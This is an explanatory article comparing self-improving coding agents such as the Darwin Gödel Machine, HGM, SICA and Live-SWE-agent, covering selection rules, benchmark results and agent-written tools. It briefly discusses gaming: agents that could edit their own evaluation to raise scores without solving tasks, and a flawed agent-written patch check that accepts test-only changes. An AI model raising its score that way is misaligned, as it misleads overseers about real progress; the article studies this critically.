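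The HGM also separates editing from testing. SICA and the DGM create a child and immediately run it on a batch of tasks. As Wang and colleagues point out, a child that fails nine tasks in a row then goes on using up tests while a more promising older agent gets none. The HGM assigns one task at a time. To choose which agent to test, it uses Thompson sampling again, this time with each agent's own results. It creates a new agent whenever

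$$N^{0.6} \ge |T|,$$

where $N$ is the number of tests so far and $|T|$ the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents. With the same 800 tests, the DGM could put only 13 agents through its full set of 60 tasks.

At the end of its run, HGM chooses among agents that have been tested very different numbers of times. It scores each agent by the first percentile of the distribution over its success rate, a value that the true rate very probably exceeds, and returns the agent with the highest score. An agent that succeeds in 45 of 60 attempts scores about 60 percent, so HGM ranks it above an agent that succeeds in all five of its attempts, which scores about 46 percent.

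Wang and colleagues compared the three methods, giving each one 800 tests, the same language models and the same starting agent, which they adapted from the DGM's. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
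| DGM | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The HGM beats the DGM by about two tasks on each benchmark, a margin that could easily be luck. SICA's result on SWE-bench Verified comes from a shortened run, because SICA kept exceeding the model's context window after 360 tests.

The saving in computing time is much larger, but it doesn't all come from judging agents by their descendants. The HGM also starts a new edit or test on each processor as soon as the last one finishes, so less capacity sits idle, and it tests more selectively. Wang and colleagues made all of these changes together, so their comparison does not show how well pooled scores would work in a system otherwise like the DGM.

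A budget of 800 tests also suits the HGM. If all 41 working children in the original DGM run went on to 60 tasks, that run used more than 2,800 tests, not counting the 200-task stage. The smaller budget makes the comparison more relevant to someone with little money, but it gives the DGM's slower exploration less time to produce results. The experiments with all three methods cost about $5,000, far less than the DGM's single SWE-bench run, though Wang and colleagues chose cheaper models.

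They also ran the HGM alone on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 8,000 tests. An agent that began with only a shell went from solving 53.2 percent of the tasks to 61.4 percent, a gain of 41 tasks. This is stronger evidence that the HGM works than the small comparison, but they ran no other rule alongside it, so the result doesn't show that another rule would have done worse.

### Keeping the rule and changing the evidence

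The Mendel Gödel Machine chooses parents and decides when to edit in the same way as the HGM, but adds comparisons between tasks and agents. Liu and colleagues ran it against the HGM, giving each 200 tests, 24 edits and the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

Besides its large lead on Polyglot, the Mendel version beat the HGM by three tasks on a set of 60 from SWE-bench Verified. It rose from 68.3 to 78.3 percent, while the HGM reached 73.3 percent. The runs took similar amounts of time. On SWE-bench Verified, the Mendel version took 96 hours and the HGM took 93, and on Polyglot they took 40 and 44 hours. The comparisons use existing logs, so they require no extra tests.

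The two systems select slightly differently, however. When the Mendel version compares two agents on the same task and only one has solved it, the agent that failed does the editing. The parent that Thompson sampling picked may therefore serve only as an example for another agent. If both failed, the agent from the stronger lineage normally does the editing.

The Mendel version gives extra weight to tasks that other agents have failed. This may also distort the pooled scores a little, because an agent that happens to face more of these hard tasks will score lower than an equally good agent that faces fewer.

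The Mendel version's improvements carried over to other tasks better than the HGM's did. Liu and colleagues tested the agents from the Polyglot runs, without further edits, on parts of two other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, the starting agent solved 16.7 percent of tasks, the HGM's agent 13.3 and the Mendel version's 26.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, the starting agent solved 41.7 percent, the HGM's agent 43.3 and the Mendel version's 55.0. The agents from the SWE-bench Verified runs also outperformed their starting agent when Liu and colleagues swapped in two DeepSeek models. With the larger model, the starting agent solved 45 percent, the HGM's agent 70 and the Mendel version's 75.

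This makes a reasonable but not strong case that better evidence for each edit can help at least as much as a better choice of parent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few repeat runs, and the Mendel version's advantage was much larger on Polyglot than on SWE-bench Verified.

Other recent systems combine selection with new sources of information. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), Group-Evolving Agents lets agents from different branches contribute to one edit. The Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer agent that evolves along with the coding agent. The reviewer's comments on each Polyglot task provide a signal before the full test.

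### Making the improvement procedure editable

All of these rules look for agents that will have good descendants. In *Hyperagents*, an agent can also improve its descendants by editing its meta agent, the part that decides what to change. (The other part, the task agent, solves the benchmark problems.)

Zhang and colleagues designed this system mainly for work other than coding, where solving more tasks need not make an agent better at modifying itself. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, does not necessarily get better at programming. Because the meta agent is editable, the system can improve how it makes changes even when the tasks do not exercise that skill.

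In experiments, agents added features such as a persistent memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed. To test whether such changes were useful in themselves, Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and had them create new agents for grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The evolved agents were still effective at this, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent rather than the task agent. This is better evidence than a rising benchmark score that the agents had become better at self-improvement, because it tests their ability to create agents in a field where the task agent's skills are of little use.

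The main experiments kept the DGM's method of choosing parents, which does not suit agents with an editable meta agent well. An edit that improves only the meta agent leaves the task agent's score unchanged apart from chance, so it does not raise the agent's odds of becoming a parent. Any benefit appears later, in the scores of the agent's descendants, while each working child lowers the agent's own odds. Pooling scores over a clade (an agent and its descendants), as the HGM does, would give the agent some credit for its descendants' scores.

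Zhang and colleagues kept the selection rule fixed to isolate the effect of editing the meta agent. In preliminary experiments, they also let the system revise its own rule for choosing parents. Allowing it to edit the evaluation too would be riskier, because an agent could then raise its score without solving more tasks.

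## The tools the agents wrote

Robeyns and colleagues describe each of the 14 changes SICA made in a line or two. For the DGM, Zhang and colleagues print the full patches that led to the best agent on each benchmark, six for SWE-bench Verified and four for Polyglot. The table sorts all 24 changes by purpose and numbers them in order within each run or lineage.

| Job | SICA | DGM, SWE-bench Verified | DGM, Polyglot |
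|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files | 1 Smart Editor; 2 quick overwrite tool; 3 diff-based edits; 6 input normalizer; 7 edit verification; 10 routing of editing tasks; 11 size threshold of 100 KB | 2 viewing by line range; 3 string replacement | 2 new editor commands; 3 changed insertion |
| Finding code | 5 code context summarizer; 9 syntax-tree symbol locator; 12 hybrid locator; 14 narrower parsing | – | – |
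| Saving context | 8 shorter diffs; 13 diffs adapted to the code | 4 summary of a long history | – |
| Checking and retrying | 4 simpler tests for its diff verifier | 1 patch check with retries; 5 three candidate patches; 6 memory of earlier attempts | 1 three attempts with test results; 4 detailed test reports |

The DGM's ten patches all rework the editor, the code that calls the model, or the loop that runs an attempt. None adds a separate tool, perhaps because o1 is instructed to prefer changing an existing tool to adding a new one. SICA added separate tools, mostly for editing and finding code, but none of its changes gives the agent a second attempt at a task. This may be because the extra time and cost of another attempt lower SICA's utility but not the DGM's score.

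### Editing files

SICA's agent first worked on its slow whole-file edits. In round 1 it wrote the Smart Editor, which chooses among several editing methods depending on the edit. In round 2 it added a faster way to overwrite a file, and in round 3 it gave the Smart Editor edits based on diffs and text patterns. A diff-based edit contains only the changed lines and a few unchanged lines that the harness uses to locate the change, so correcting one line takes perhaps ten lines of output, however long the file is.

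The later editing changes are mostly about reliability and speed. One component cleans up the model's input before the edit runs, another tracks each file's state, and files above 100 KB get less processing. In round 10, the main agent gained a step that detects file-editing tasks and routes them differently, which may suit SICA's file-editing benchmark better than everyday work.

A better editor also helps with the next self-modification. In the DiffSummarizer session described earlier, the agent corrected its own test case with `diff_patch_edit`. This tool is not among SICA's starting tools, so the agent had presumably written it in an earlier round.

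The DGM's agent improved its editor in two steps. The first let the `view` command take a pair of line numbers, so the model can read, for example, lines 380 to 420 of a file with their original numbering. The second replaced the file-overwriting command with `str_replace`. The model supplies a piece of existing text and its replacement, and the tool makes the change only if the existing text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise it leaves the file unchanged and returns an error.

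Suppose the faulty line in the calendar library appears in two functions. The model's first request fails because the text matches both places, so the model has to try again with the function's first line included, which makes the text unique. This takes an extra call but prevents the agent from repairing the wrong function. The rule also blocks an edit when the model gives text that isn't in the file.

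The Polyglot lineage got a similar editor in a single patch. The patch added viewing by line range, unique-string replacement, insertion at a line number and an undo command, which relies on the tool storing a file's old contents before each write. It kept the command for overwriting. The next patch changed insertion so that text meant for line 5, for example, goes after that line instead of before it. But the tool still rejects line numbers below 1, so the insert command can no longer put text above the first line of a file. The agent would have to use string replacement for that.

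### Two editors from one idea

Zhang and colleagues compare two agents from the SWE-bench run to show how much the implementation of an idea can matter. Both agents received finer editing, but Agent 24, whose editor is the `str_replace` version, scored 40.5 percent, while Agent 6 scored 23.3 percent. Agent 24 became the ancestor of many later agents.

Agent 6 kept the old `edit` command and gave it three modes. One still overwrites the file. Another takes a list of actions, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces a single numbered line. The third replaces a "token", meaning any piece of text. (The suggestions from o1 that Zhang and colleagues print for the two agents seem to have been swapped, since each describes the other agent's code.)

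The token mode doesn't require a unique match and changes every occurrence in the file. One of the agent's tests replaces 42 with 100 in a sample that contains 42 once. In a file that also contained 1420, the same request would change that number to 11000. The line mode avoids this, but the model must give the right line numbers, and deleting ten lines takes ten actions.

A safety check causes more trouble. Before it saves a line or token edit, the tool compares the first three lines of the file before and after the change, and then does the same for the last three. It uses a similarity measure from Python's standard library,

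$$r = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ the total number of characters in the two pieces of text. If $r$ is below 0.7 at either end of the file, the tool refuses the edit.

Take a file that begins with these lines:

```python
import os
import re
import sys
```

The agent tries to add `import json` at the top, so that the first three lines would import `json`, `os` and `re`. The longest stretch the two versions share is the pair of lines for `os` and `re`, which is 19 characters with the line break. The two versions total 61 characters, so $r = 38/61 \approx 0.62$, and the tool rejects the edit. Adding a new function at the end of a file will usually fail too, because the last three lines are then completely different. These are two of the most common edits in Python, and the agent must often go back to overwriting the file or using the shell to make them.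 The agent's own tests did not reveal the problem, because none of them adds a line at the start or end of a file.

However, differences other than the two editors could explain part of the 17-point gap between the agents. Agent 6 started with the base agent's editor, while agent 24 had already inherited the ability to view files by line range and the patch check with retries. The scores also seem to come from different sets of tasks, since 23.3 percent is 14 of 60 and 40.5 percent is 81 of 200. Still, the code gives good reasons to expect agent 6's editor to be worse.

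### Finding code

To repair a function, an agent first has to find its definition. A plain text search for the function's name also returns every call, import and comment that mentions it. SICA's first tool for finding code, the code context summarizer, uses the search program ripgrep to extract and condense relevant code, so the agent has less to read.

The symbol locator from round 9 parses a file into an abstract syntax tree (AST), in which a function definition and a call to that function are different kinds of node. This lets it return only the definition. The score on SICA's own test of locating symbols rose from 33 to 40 percent in that round. Each language needs its own parser, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the agent was exploiting the fact that most of their benchmark code is in Python. They blame the low scores on the test, because some of the names to be located belong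 to external libraries that were not installed.

Parsing every file in a large repository is slow. In round 12 the agent combined the two approaches, with ripgrep to find candidates and the parser to confirm them. A minimal version, invented here to show the mechanism, might look like this:

```python
import ast
import subprocess
from pathlib import Path

def find_definition(name, directory):
    search = subprocess.run(
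        ["rg", "-lwF", "--type", "py", "--", name, directory],
        capture_output=True, text=True)
    for file in search.stdout.splitlines():
        tree = ast.parse(Path(file).read_text())
        for node in ast.walk(tree):
            if (isinstance(node, (ast.FunctionDef, ast.ClassDef))
                    and node.name == name):
                return f"{file}:{node.lineno}:{node.col_offset}"
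    return "No definition found."
```

If 12 of 400 files mention the name, this version parses at most those 12. The round 14 locator parses only the relevant regions of a file.

The best DGM agents have no code search tool and use the shell to search instead. This is a little surprising, because code search is Zhang and colleagues' first example of a tool one might expect to help. The shell may have been good enough.

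### Saving context

Everything an agent reads or writes stays in the model's input for later calls, so the input grows, costs more to process and eventually exceeds the model's limit. SICA's harness keeps the files the agent has open near the beginning of this input. When the agent edits one, the harness adds a diff at the end and updates the file itself only after several diffs have accumulated. Until then, the earlier text stays the same, so the model's provider can reuse its stored computation for that part, which makes the next call faster and cheaper.

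The size of each diff therefore affects every later call. In round 8, SICA's agent cut the unchanged lines around each change in the diff. In round 13, it chose which lines to cut based on the code, using a syntax tree for Python and text patterns for other files. Shorter diffs save tokens, but they also show the model less of the code around its edit.

The DGM's agent wrote code for the other problem, running out of room in the context window. When the model's provider rejects a call because the input is too long, the code has the model summarise everything except the last two messages, then repeats the call with the summary in place of the older messages. If the summary fails, the code keeps only the first message and the last two.

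The code leaves tool results unchanged only in the last two messages and folds older ones into the summary or drops them, although a comment in the code says that tool results stay as they are. A worse problem arises when one of the last two messages is very long, for example because the agent has just printed an enormous log. The shortened history is then still too long, so the function calls itself to summarise again, and it sets no limit on the number of tries.

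### Checking and retrying

An agent can finish working on a bug report without changing any of the faulty code. The first patch in the DGM's SWE-bench lineage is meant to catch this. It reads the names of the changed files from the agent's diff and rejects the attempt if there are none or if they are all test files. The harness then restores the repository, adds a note about the failure to the prompt, and lets the agent try again, up to three attempts in total.

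The check classifies a file as a test if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_` or ends with `_test.py`, and it uses no other criteria.

| Changed file | What it is | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| `tests/test_views.py` | test | test |
| `app/views_test.py` | test | test |
| `sympy/core/tests/test_basic.py` | test | source code |
| `reproduce_bug.py` | temporary script | source code |

The path in the third row begins with `sympy/` and ends with `test_basic.py`, so it matches none of the three patterns. An agent that changes only this file has not repaired anything, but the harness accepts its patch. It would have been enough to look at the parts of the path separately:

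```python
from pathlib import PurePosixPath

def is_test_file(path):
    p = PurePosixPath(path)
    return ("tests" in p.parts
            or p.name.startswith("test_")
            or p.name.endswith("_test.py"))
```

The temporary script in the last row would still pass as source code. The original check also ignores deleted files, so it wrongly rejects a patch that fixes a bug only by deleting files.

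The agent wrote five tests for the check, but their sample paths follow the layout of its own repository, where tests are in a top-level `tests` directory. The benchmark was unlikely to reveal the mistake either, because all 60 tasks in the DGM's standard evaluation come from Django and Sphinx, which also keep their tests at the top level. The larger set of 200 adds 22 tasks from Astropy, an astronomy library that keeps its tests inside the package. No later patch in the lineage corrects the rule.

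The fifth patch uses the check to collect several solutions. The agent now makes three attempts even if the first is acceptable, and the harness runs the project's existing tests on each patch that passes the check. A language model then compares the patches and their test reports and chooses one. The limit on attempts is also three, so the agent does not replace a rejected one, and the model may have only one or two patches to compare.

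The sixth patch gives each new attempt the patches from earlier attempts, with their test scores and reports, and tells the model to write a solution that overcomes their limitations or takes a different approach. It also makes the harness pick the patch with the best test score and have the model choose only if there is a tie. Previously, the model could have chosen a patch that broke more tests.

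Existing tests can show that a patch has broken something, but they provide little evidence of whether it fixes the reported bug. They also make the flaw in the patch check more serious. A patch that changes only a nested test file leaves the program unchanged, so it will probably pass the existing tests and could tie with a real repair, or beat one that breaks something.

On Polyglot, the first patch introduced a similar loop. The agent makes up to three attempts, sees the test results from earlier attempts, and stops once the tests pass. It presumably writes these tests itself, since it never sees the results of the benchmark's own tests. If no attempt passes, the harness submits the last one, even if an earlier attempt came closer.

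The loop also reports misleading numbers. It counts occurrences of "PASS" and "ok" in the output as passed tests, and occurrences of "FAIL" and "not ok" as failures. Because "not ok" contains "ok", each of these failures also counts as a pass. If one test passes and two fail in this format, the loop reports three passed and two failed, out of a total of five. For Python, JavaScript and Rust, the fourth patch parses individual results instead of counting strings, and includes error messages and advice, such as dealing with runtime errors first. C++, Go and Java still use the old method.

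SICA's agent also wrote checking tools when its tasks required them. In its separate run on mathematics and science questions, it added a symbolic calculator and components for verifying mathematical answers.

### How much of this was new

Sakana AI writes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, its public summary of the project, that open-ended exploration helps the system discover "truly novel solutions". The patches support a more modest claim. A printed patch includes some unchanged lines around each edit that show what the file already contained.

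In the first patch of the SWE-bench lineage, one unchanged line imports two functions: `score_tie_breaker`, which the three-candidate loop later uses to choose a winner, and the function that turns a test report into a score. Python would have stopped with an error if either had not existed, so both must have been in the base agent. The old code also contains part of a prompt for running regression tests (tests for whether old features still work), and none of the later patches adds the methods that run them.

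The base agent's main procedure made a single attempt and used none of these functions. The agent added a loop that produces several patches and passes them to code that people had already written. Zhang and colleagues count "peer-review mechanisms" among the DGM's improvements, which is accurate in describing the loop but gives the agent too much credit for the reviewer.

The base agent's code also had a place for the summary of long histories. Under a comment about the context limit, it already tested for the error that signals too much input, but the branch for handling that error was empty. On Polyglot, the base agent already had a table of test commands for each language, and the new loop calls those commands.

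The models seem to have reproduced the editor from memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes in two runs, and both times it named the replacement command `str_replace`, its arguments `old_str` and `new_str`, and the new viewing option `view_range`. Anthropic had released a text editor tool for Claude in October 2024 that uses all of these names. That tool also has the `insert` and `undo_edit` commands that appear in the Polyglot lineage. The base agent's editor seems to be a cut-down version of the same tool, in which case these patches mostly restored features that had been removed.

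Most of the other features had precedents in agents from 2024. SWE-agent showed files in sections, edited them by line range, searched directories and shortened old output to save context. AutoCodeRover used syntax trees to find classes and methods, as SICA's locator does. Agentless generated many candidate patches and used regression tests to help choose one. Zhang and colleagues cite all three. SICA may have come up with its hybrid locator's combination of text search and parsing on its own, but running the text search first is a routine way to save time.

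The agents still had to pick these features from many plausible ones and get them to work in an unfamiliar harness. That is useful engineering, but mostly rediscovery. The least familiar mechanism in the printed patches is probably agent 6's similarity check, which blocks adding an import at the top of a file.

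## Writing tools in the middle of a task

SICA and the DGM settled on their editors and retry loops before users gave them any tasks, so they use the same ones for every task. Live-SWE-agent, a project from November 2025, instead starts each task with only a shell, writes scripts when it needs them, and does not carry them over to the next task.

### Two additions to a minimal agent

OpenAutoCoder's *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), the project's public repository, describes the system as mini-SWE-agent with very few modifications. To use it, people install mini-SWE-agent and select a different configuration file. At each step, the model writes its reasoning and one shell command for the harness to run. An attempt ends when the model submits its changes, or after 250 steps or $3 in model costs.

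The first addition is a passage in the initial prompt that invites the model to write its own tools in Python. A tool must run from the command line and print informative output or error messages. It can serve any purpose and doesn't have to be general, but the model should write at least a simple file editor. By contrast, the DGM's instructions allow o1 to propose only tools that would work in any repository.

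The second addition is a reminder below each command's output. It contains instructions for the model to review its work and decide whether a tool would help with the current task, and a warning not to rule out a tool just because basic shell commands would do. When the output reaches 10,000 characters, the harness omits the reminder and shows only the beginning and end of the output, followed by suggestions for getting less text, including writing a tool that shows selected lines.

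On the Live-SWE-agent website, the developers define a custom tool as a script that can run in the agent's environment. The model writes the script to a file with one shell command and runs it with another. Saving the script matters because mini-SWE-agent opens a new shell for every command. Directory changes and shell variables are lost by the next step, but files remain until the end of the task.

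### From a script to a repair

One script that the developers print, `search_code.py`, searches a chosen directory for a pattern. It skips folders that rarely matter, such as `.git` and `node_modules`, shows the lines around each match, and stops after 20 matches so that a common word doesn't fill the model's input. A single `grep` command can do nearly the same, but it needs many options that the model would have to get right every time.

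An invented version for the leap-day bug could look like this:

```python
#!/usr/bin/env python3
import sys
from pathlib import Path

SKIP = {".git", "__pycache__", "node_modules"}

def main():
    if len(sys.argv) != 3:
        sys.exit("Usage: search_code.py TEXT DIRECTORY")
    text, root = sys.argv[1], Path(sys.argv[2])
    shown = 0
    for path in sorted(root.rglob("*.py")):
        if SKIP & set(path.parts):
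            continue
        lines = path.read_text(errors="replace").splitlines()
        for i, line in enumerate(lines):
            if text not in line:
                continue
            if shown == 20:
                print("More than 20 matches. Narrow the search.")
                return
            shown += 1
            print(f"{path}:{i + 1}")
            print("\n".join(lines[max(0, i - 2):i + 3]), end="\n\n")
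    if shown == 0:
        print("No match.")

main()
```

Suppose the crashing function finds the same date a year later with `day.replace(year=day.year + 1)`, which raises an error on 29 February. The model saves the script as `/tmp/search_code.py` and uses it to search the library for `.replace(year=`. The output shows the reported function and, in another file, a function that calculates contract renewals in the same way. The model writes a helper that turns 29 February into 28 February, and makes both functions call it. It runs the search again and finds only the helper, then runs the tests and submits the fix.

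The script's location also matters, because Live-SWE-agent submits its work by collecting every new or changed file in the repository. A script saved there would end up in the patch unless the agent deleted it first, while one saved in `/tmp` would be left out.

Another of the printed tools, `go_analyzer.py`, would be harder to replace with a shell command. It uses text patterns based on Go's grammar to find a file's structure and function definitions, its references to a given name, and its imports. The agent wrote the script while working on an issue in Navidrome, a music server, and went on to resolve the issue, which the best earlier agent had failed to do. This is only one task, and the agent might have solved it without the script.

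The developers also compared the code of all the scripts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. Editors, viewers and search tools formed recognisable groups, with some variation inside each. Scripts for Open Library, a book catalogue whose data has a specialised format, formed a separate group. There were many editors partly because the developers' prompt asks for one in every task.

### Scores and costs

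Live-SWE-agent solved 77.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro. A few days later OpenAutoCoder announced a score of 79.2 percent with Claude Opus 4.5, ahead of every other open-source harness and close to the score of the harness Anthropic had built for its own tests. The average cost per task on the project's leaderboard is 68 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 27 cents with GPT-5 and 5 cents with GPT-5-mini.

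Headline scores like these depend heavily on the model, so comparisons that use the same model are better evidence about the tools. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.8 percent at 73 cents per task. SWE-agent scored 43.6 percent with the same model, a difference of about 16 tasks. SWE-agent has nearly 7,000 lines of code, including hand-made tools for viewing and editing files, so inviting the agent to write scripts seems to have worked at least as well as that engineering.

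The 45.8 percent was a record at the time, but newer systems score much higher. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey that now covers papers up to May 2026, reports 80.3 percent for systems built on Claude Fable 5.

The developers also compared Live-SWE-agent with SICA, the DGM and the HGM on the 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the HGM experiments. Live-SWE-agent needed no preparation and solved five more tasks than the HGM's agent, the best of the other three. But the HGM started from different code, and the comparison doesn't include plain mini-SWE-agent, so some of the five-task lead may come from Live-SWE-agent's better starting code.

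### Without the reminder, and with weaker models

To measure the effect of the invitation and the reminders, the developers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Plain mini-SWE-agent solved 31 of them. The agent solved 32 with the invitation in the initial prompt but no reminders, and 38 with both.

Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the reminder, yet the reminder increased the average number of tools the agent wrote only slightly, from 2.92 to 3.28 per task. The developers think it leads the model to write tools that suit the particular issue. Regularly prompting the model to review its work might also help, whether or not it then writes a tool. The developers could have separated the two explanations by testing a reminder that asked for reflection without mentioning tools.

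The benefit also depended on the model. The table gives the percentage of the same 50 tasks solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 44 | 14 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 60 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 76 |

GPT-5-Nano lost more than two thirds of its score. According to the developers, it didn't understand why it should create tools and often got stuck in loops. They concluded that stronger models gain more from creating tools and expected the advantage to grow as models improve.

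Later results don't support that expectation. *SWE-Doctor* (2026), which introduces a debugging agent based on mini-SWE-agent, independently compares the two harnesses using five newer models. The comparison covers 436 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and 107 from the Python projects in SWE-bench Pro. Scores are again percentages.

| Model | Verified, mini | Verified, Live | Pro, mini | Pro, Live |
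|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8 | 72.5 | 55.1 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.4 | 67.4 | 44.9 | 40.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2 | 72.2 | 57.9 | 52.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 75.5 | 72.7 | 48.6 | 55.1 |
| Average | 73.7 | 71.8 | 50.5 | 51.4 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the tool-writing agent was ahead with only one model, by less than a point. On SWE-bench Pro, it was ahead with three of the five models, but the average lead was about one task.

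Results also vary between runs. With GPT-5.4-mini, Live-SWE-agent trailed by nearly five points on the 107 Pro tasks, but over five runs on 50 Pro tasks it led by 45.2 percent to 42.4. Its score had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across those five runs. The original 14-point gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much larger than that, so it was probably not all luck, but it hasn't carried over to newer models.

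One plausible reason is that newer models write scripts without encouragement. *CUAWright* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer and can save code in a workspace. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent saved at least one script in 84.8 percent of the tasks in OSWorld 2, a benchmark of computer use. To find medical records among the files on a desktop, for example, it wrote a script that combined all the images into one so they could be read together. If mini-SWE-agent with a 2026 model already writes scripts like this when it works on bug reports, the invitation would add little. Counting the scripts in both agents' logs would show whether it does.

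Tool writing may still save money. In the *SWE-Doctor* comparison, Live-SWE-agent cost 40 cents per Pro task and mini-SWE-agent 52, though their costs on SWE-bench Verified were almost equal. *Learning from Repair Experience* (2026), which studies agents that repair security vulnerabilities, similarly found that writing tools mainly made the agent more efficient, while keeping experience from earlier repairs did more to raise the best performance it could reach. But when Live-SWE-agent's developers tested it on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, it cost more than mini-SWE-agent, at 66 cents per task compared with 59, and solved three more tasks.

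### Before the task or during it

The clearest advantage of writing tools during the task is that it requires no spending before the first task. If writing tools adds 7 cents per task, as it did on SWE-bench Multilingual, the $22,000 spent on the DGM's SWE-bench run would cover that added cost for about 300,000 tasks. A company with that many bug reports could still be better off improving the harness in advance, but only if the improved harness solved more of them.

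A tool written during the task can also fit it more closely. A Go analyser doesn't help in a Django repository, so a between-task search that scores agents on Python projects would not reward building one. However, the model doing the task must also be able to design the tool, which GPT-5-Nano could not do. When tools are written before the task, a more capable model can write them.

Writing tools between tasks makes reuse easier. At about three scripts per task, Live-SWE-agent would write around 1,600 for all of SWE-bench Verified, many of them slightly different versions of the same editor. Even within a task, a script may get little use. The *CUAWright* agent wrote 776 executable files and ran only 24.7 percent of them more than once. A script that runs once can still be worth writing, as with the combined medical images, but it saves no later work.

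The two approaches also differ in how much testing a tool gets before the agent relies on it. The DGM runs a working child on dozens of tasks before its score counts. In Live-SWE-agent, the first serious test of a script is the task that needs it, and some faults are easy to miss. The search script above reads only `.py` files. If a web template contained a third copy of the leap-day calculation, the script would omit it without a warning, and the model might conclude that it had found every copy.

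Benchmark runs don't catch every faulty tool either, because they score the whole agent. A fault they miss stays in the harness, as the flaw in the DGM's patch check did, whereas a bad script in Live-SWE-agent can spoil only one task.

### Whether a discarded tool extends the harness

There is a reasonable case that an agent changes its own harness when it writes `search_code.py` during a task. The script gives the agent an action it lacked at the start, and the agent's later steps depend on it. Zhou and colleagues distinguish tools from the project code that the agent delivers. The script is a tool under that distinction because it supports further work and is not part of the repair. OpenAutoCoder goes further and describes the agent as "self-evolving", on the grounds that an agent is itself software and can change its own behaviour while it runs.

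One argument against counting such a script as an extension of the harness is that mini-SWE-agent's harness code is the same before, during and after the task. The model still has one tool, the shell, and uses it to run the script. Another argument is that this definition would be too broad. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) points out that coding agents in general write, run and debug their own scripts as they work. If each of those scripts extended the harness, nearly every coding agent would be routinely modifying itself.

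Live-SWE-agent extends what it can do only for the length of one task, so it does not modify itself under the definition used so far, which requires the edit to persist in later runs. That could change with a small addition its developers propose, which is to save useful scripts and lessons and load them in later tasks.

### Keeping the tools

An agent that saves scripts needs a rule for which ones to keep, because keeping every script that runs can hurt its performance. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics*, using agents that answer questions from a data lake, a large and loosely organised collection of tables and files. With a limit of 15 steps per question, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 35.8 percent of the questions in the LakeQA benchmark, but only 25.8 percent when given tools from ISE, an earlier method that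 keeps every tool that runs without an error.

ISE had kept a tool that searched the files line by line. It had worked once, on a simple search. In the test, 121 of its 126 calls timed out and used up steps that the agent needed to reach an answer.

Yang and colleagues' own system, TEAL, checks whether a tool helps the agent that will use it. One agent explores the data and proposes tools for the whole collection. Another reads the logs of earlier attempts and looks for wasted steps and errors. After a third agent has written the tools and a fourth has updated the instructions for using them, the working agent repeats the questions that prompted the change. TEAL keeps a change if at least one of these reruns passes three checks:

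- The agent calls the new or changed tool.
- It still produces an answer if it did before, and takes at most two extra steps or 20 percent more, whichever is larger.
- If the answer has changed, a model that compares the two logs does not find the old answer better supported.

TEAL does not need the correct answers to build its tools. On test questions not used to build the tools, Sonnet 5's score rose from 35.8 to 57.5 percent on LakeQA and from 63.2 to 72.5 percent on a second benchmark, KramaBench. When Yang and colleagues gave TEAL the correct answers while it built the tools, the KramaBench score was almost the same, at 72.7 percent.

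Keeping a tool can help an agent answer later questions, such as one about the violent crime rate in Albany County in 2018. TEAL had already scanned the collection and built a catalogue of its contents, which took about four minutes. The agent searched the catalogue, found the right table, ran one database query and submitted the result, 359.8, within four steps. Without the tools, it took nine or ten steps and picked the wrong table in two of three attempts.

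These questions all draw on the same data, so a catalogue soon saves more work than it took to build. An agent that moves between unrelated repositories would gain less from such a tool. Kept tools also lengthen the prompt at every step, and they don't always help. With limits of 20 to 30 steps, the agent sometimes did worse with tools that TEAL had developed under the same limit than with none. Tools that TEAL had developed under a tighter limit did better, probably because saving a few steps under a tight limit decides whether the agent finishes, which makes a useful tool easier to recognise.

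The agent must also choose to use the tools it has. When Yang and colleagues removed the usage instructions, the KramaBench score fell from 72.5 to 68.7 percent. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes a case of the same problem with ordinary project code. Mini-SWE-agent had written a function for centring data within groups. In the next round it read the whole function, then wrote the same logic again as part of a 262-line solution. The reference solution called the existing function and took 68 lines. Both versions pass the tests, so a benchmark score would not reveal the duplication.

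### Released agents

TEAL changes neither the model nor the working agent's harness code, so its tools can move between products. Yang and colleagues developed them in OpenHands, an open-source agent, and then used them unchanged in OpenAI's Codex CLI, where Sonnet 5's KramaBench score rose from 66.2 to 70.6 percent.

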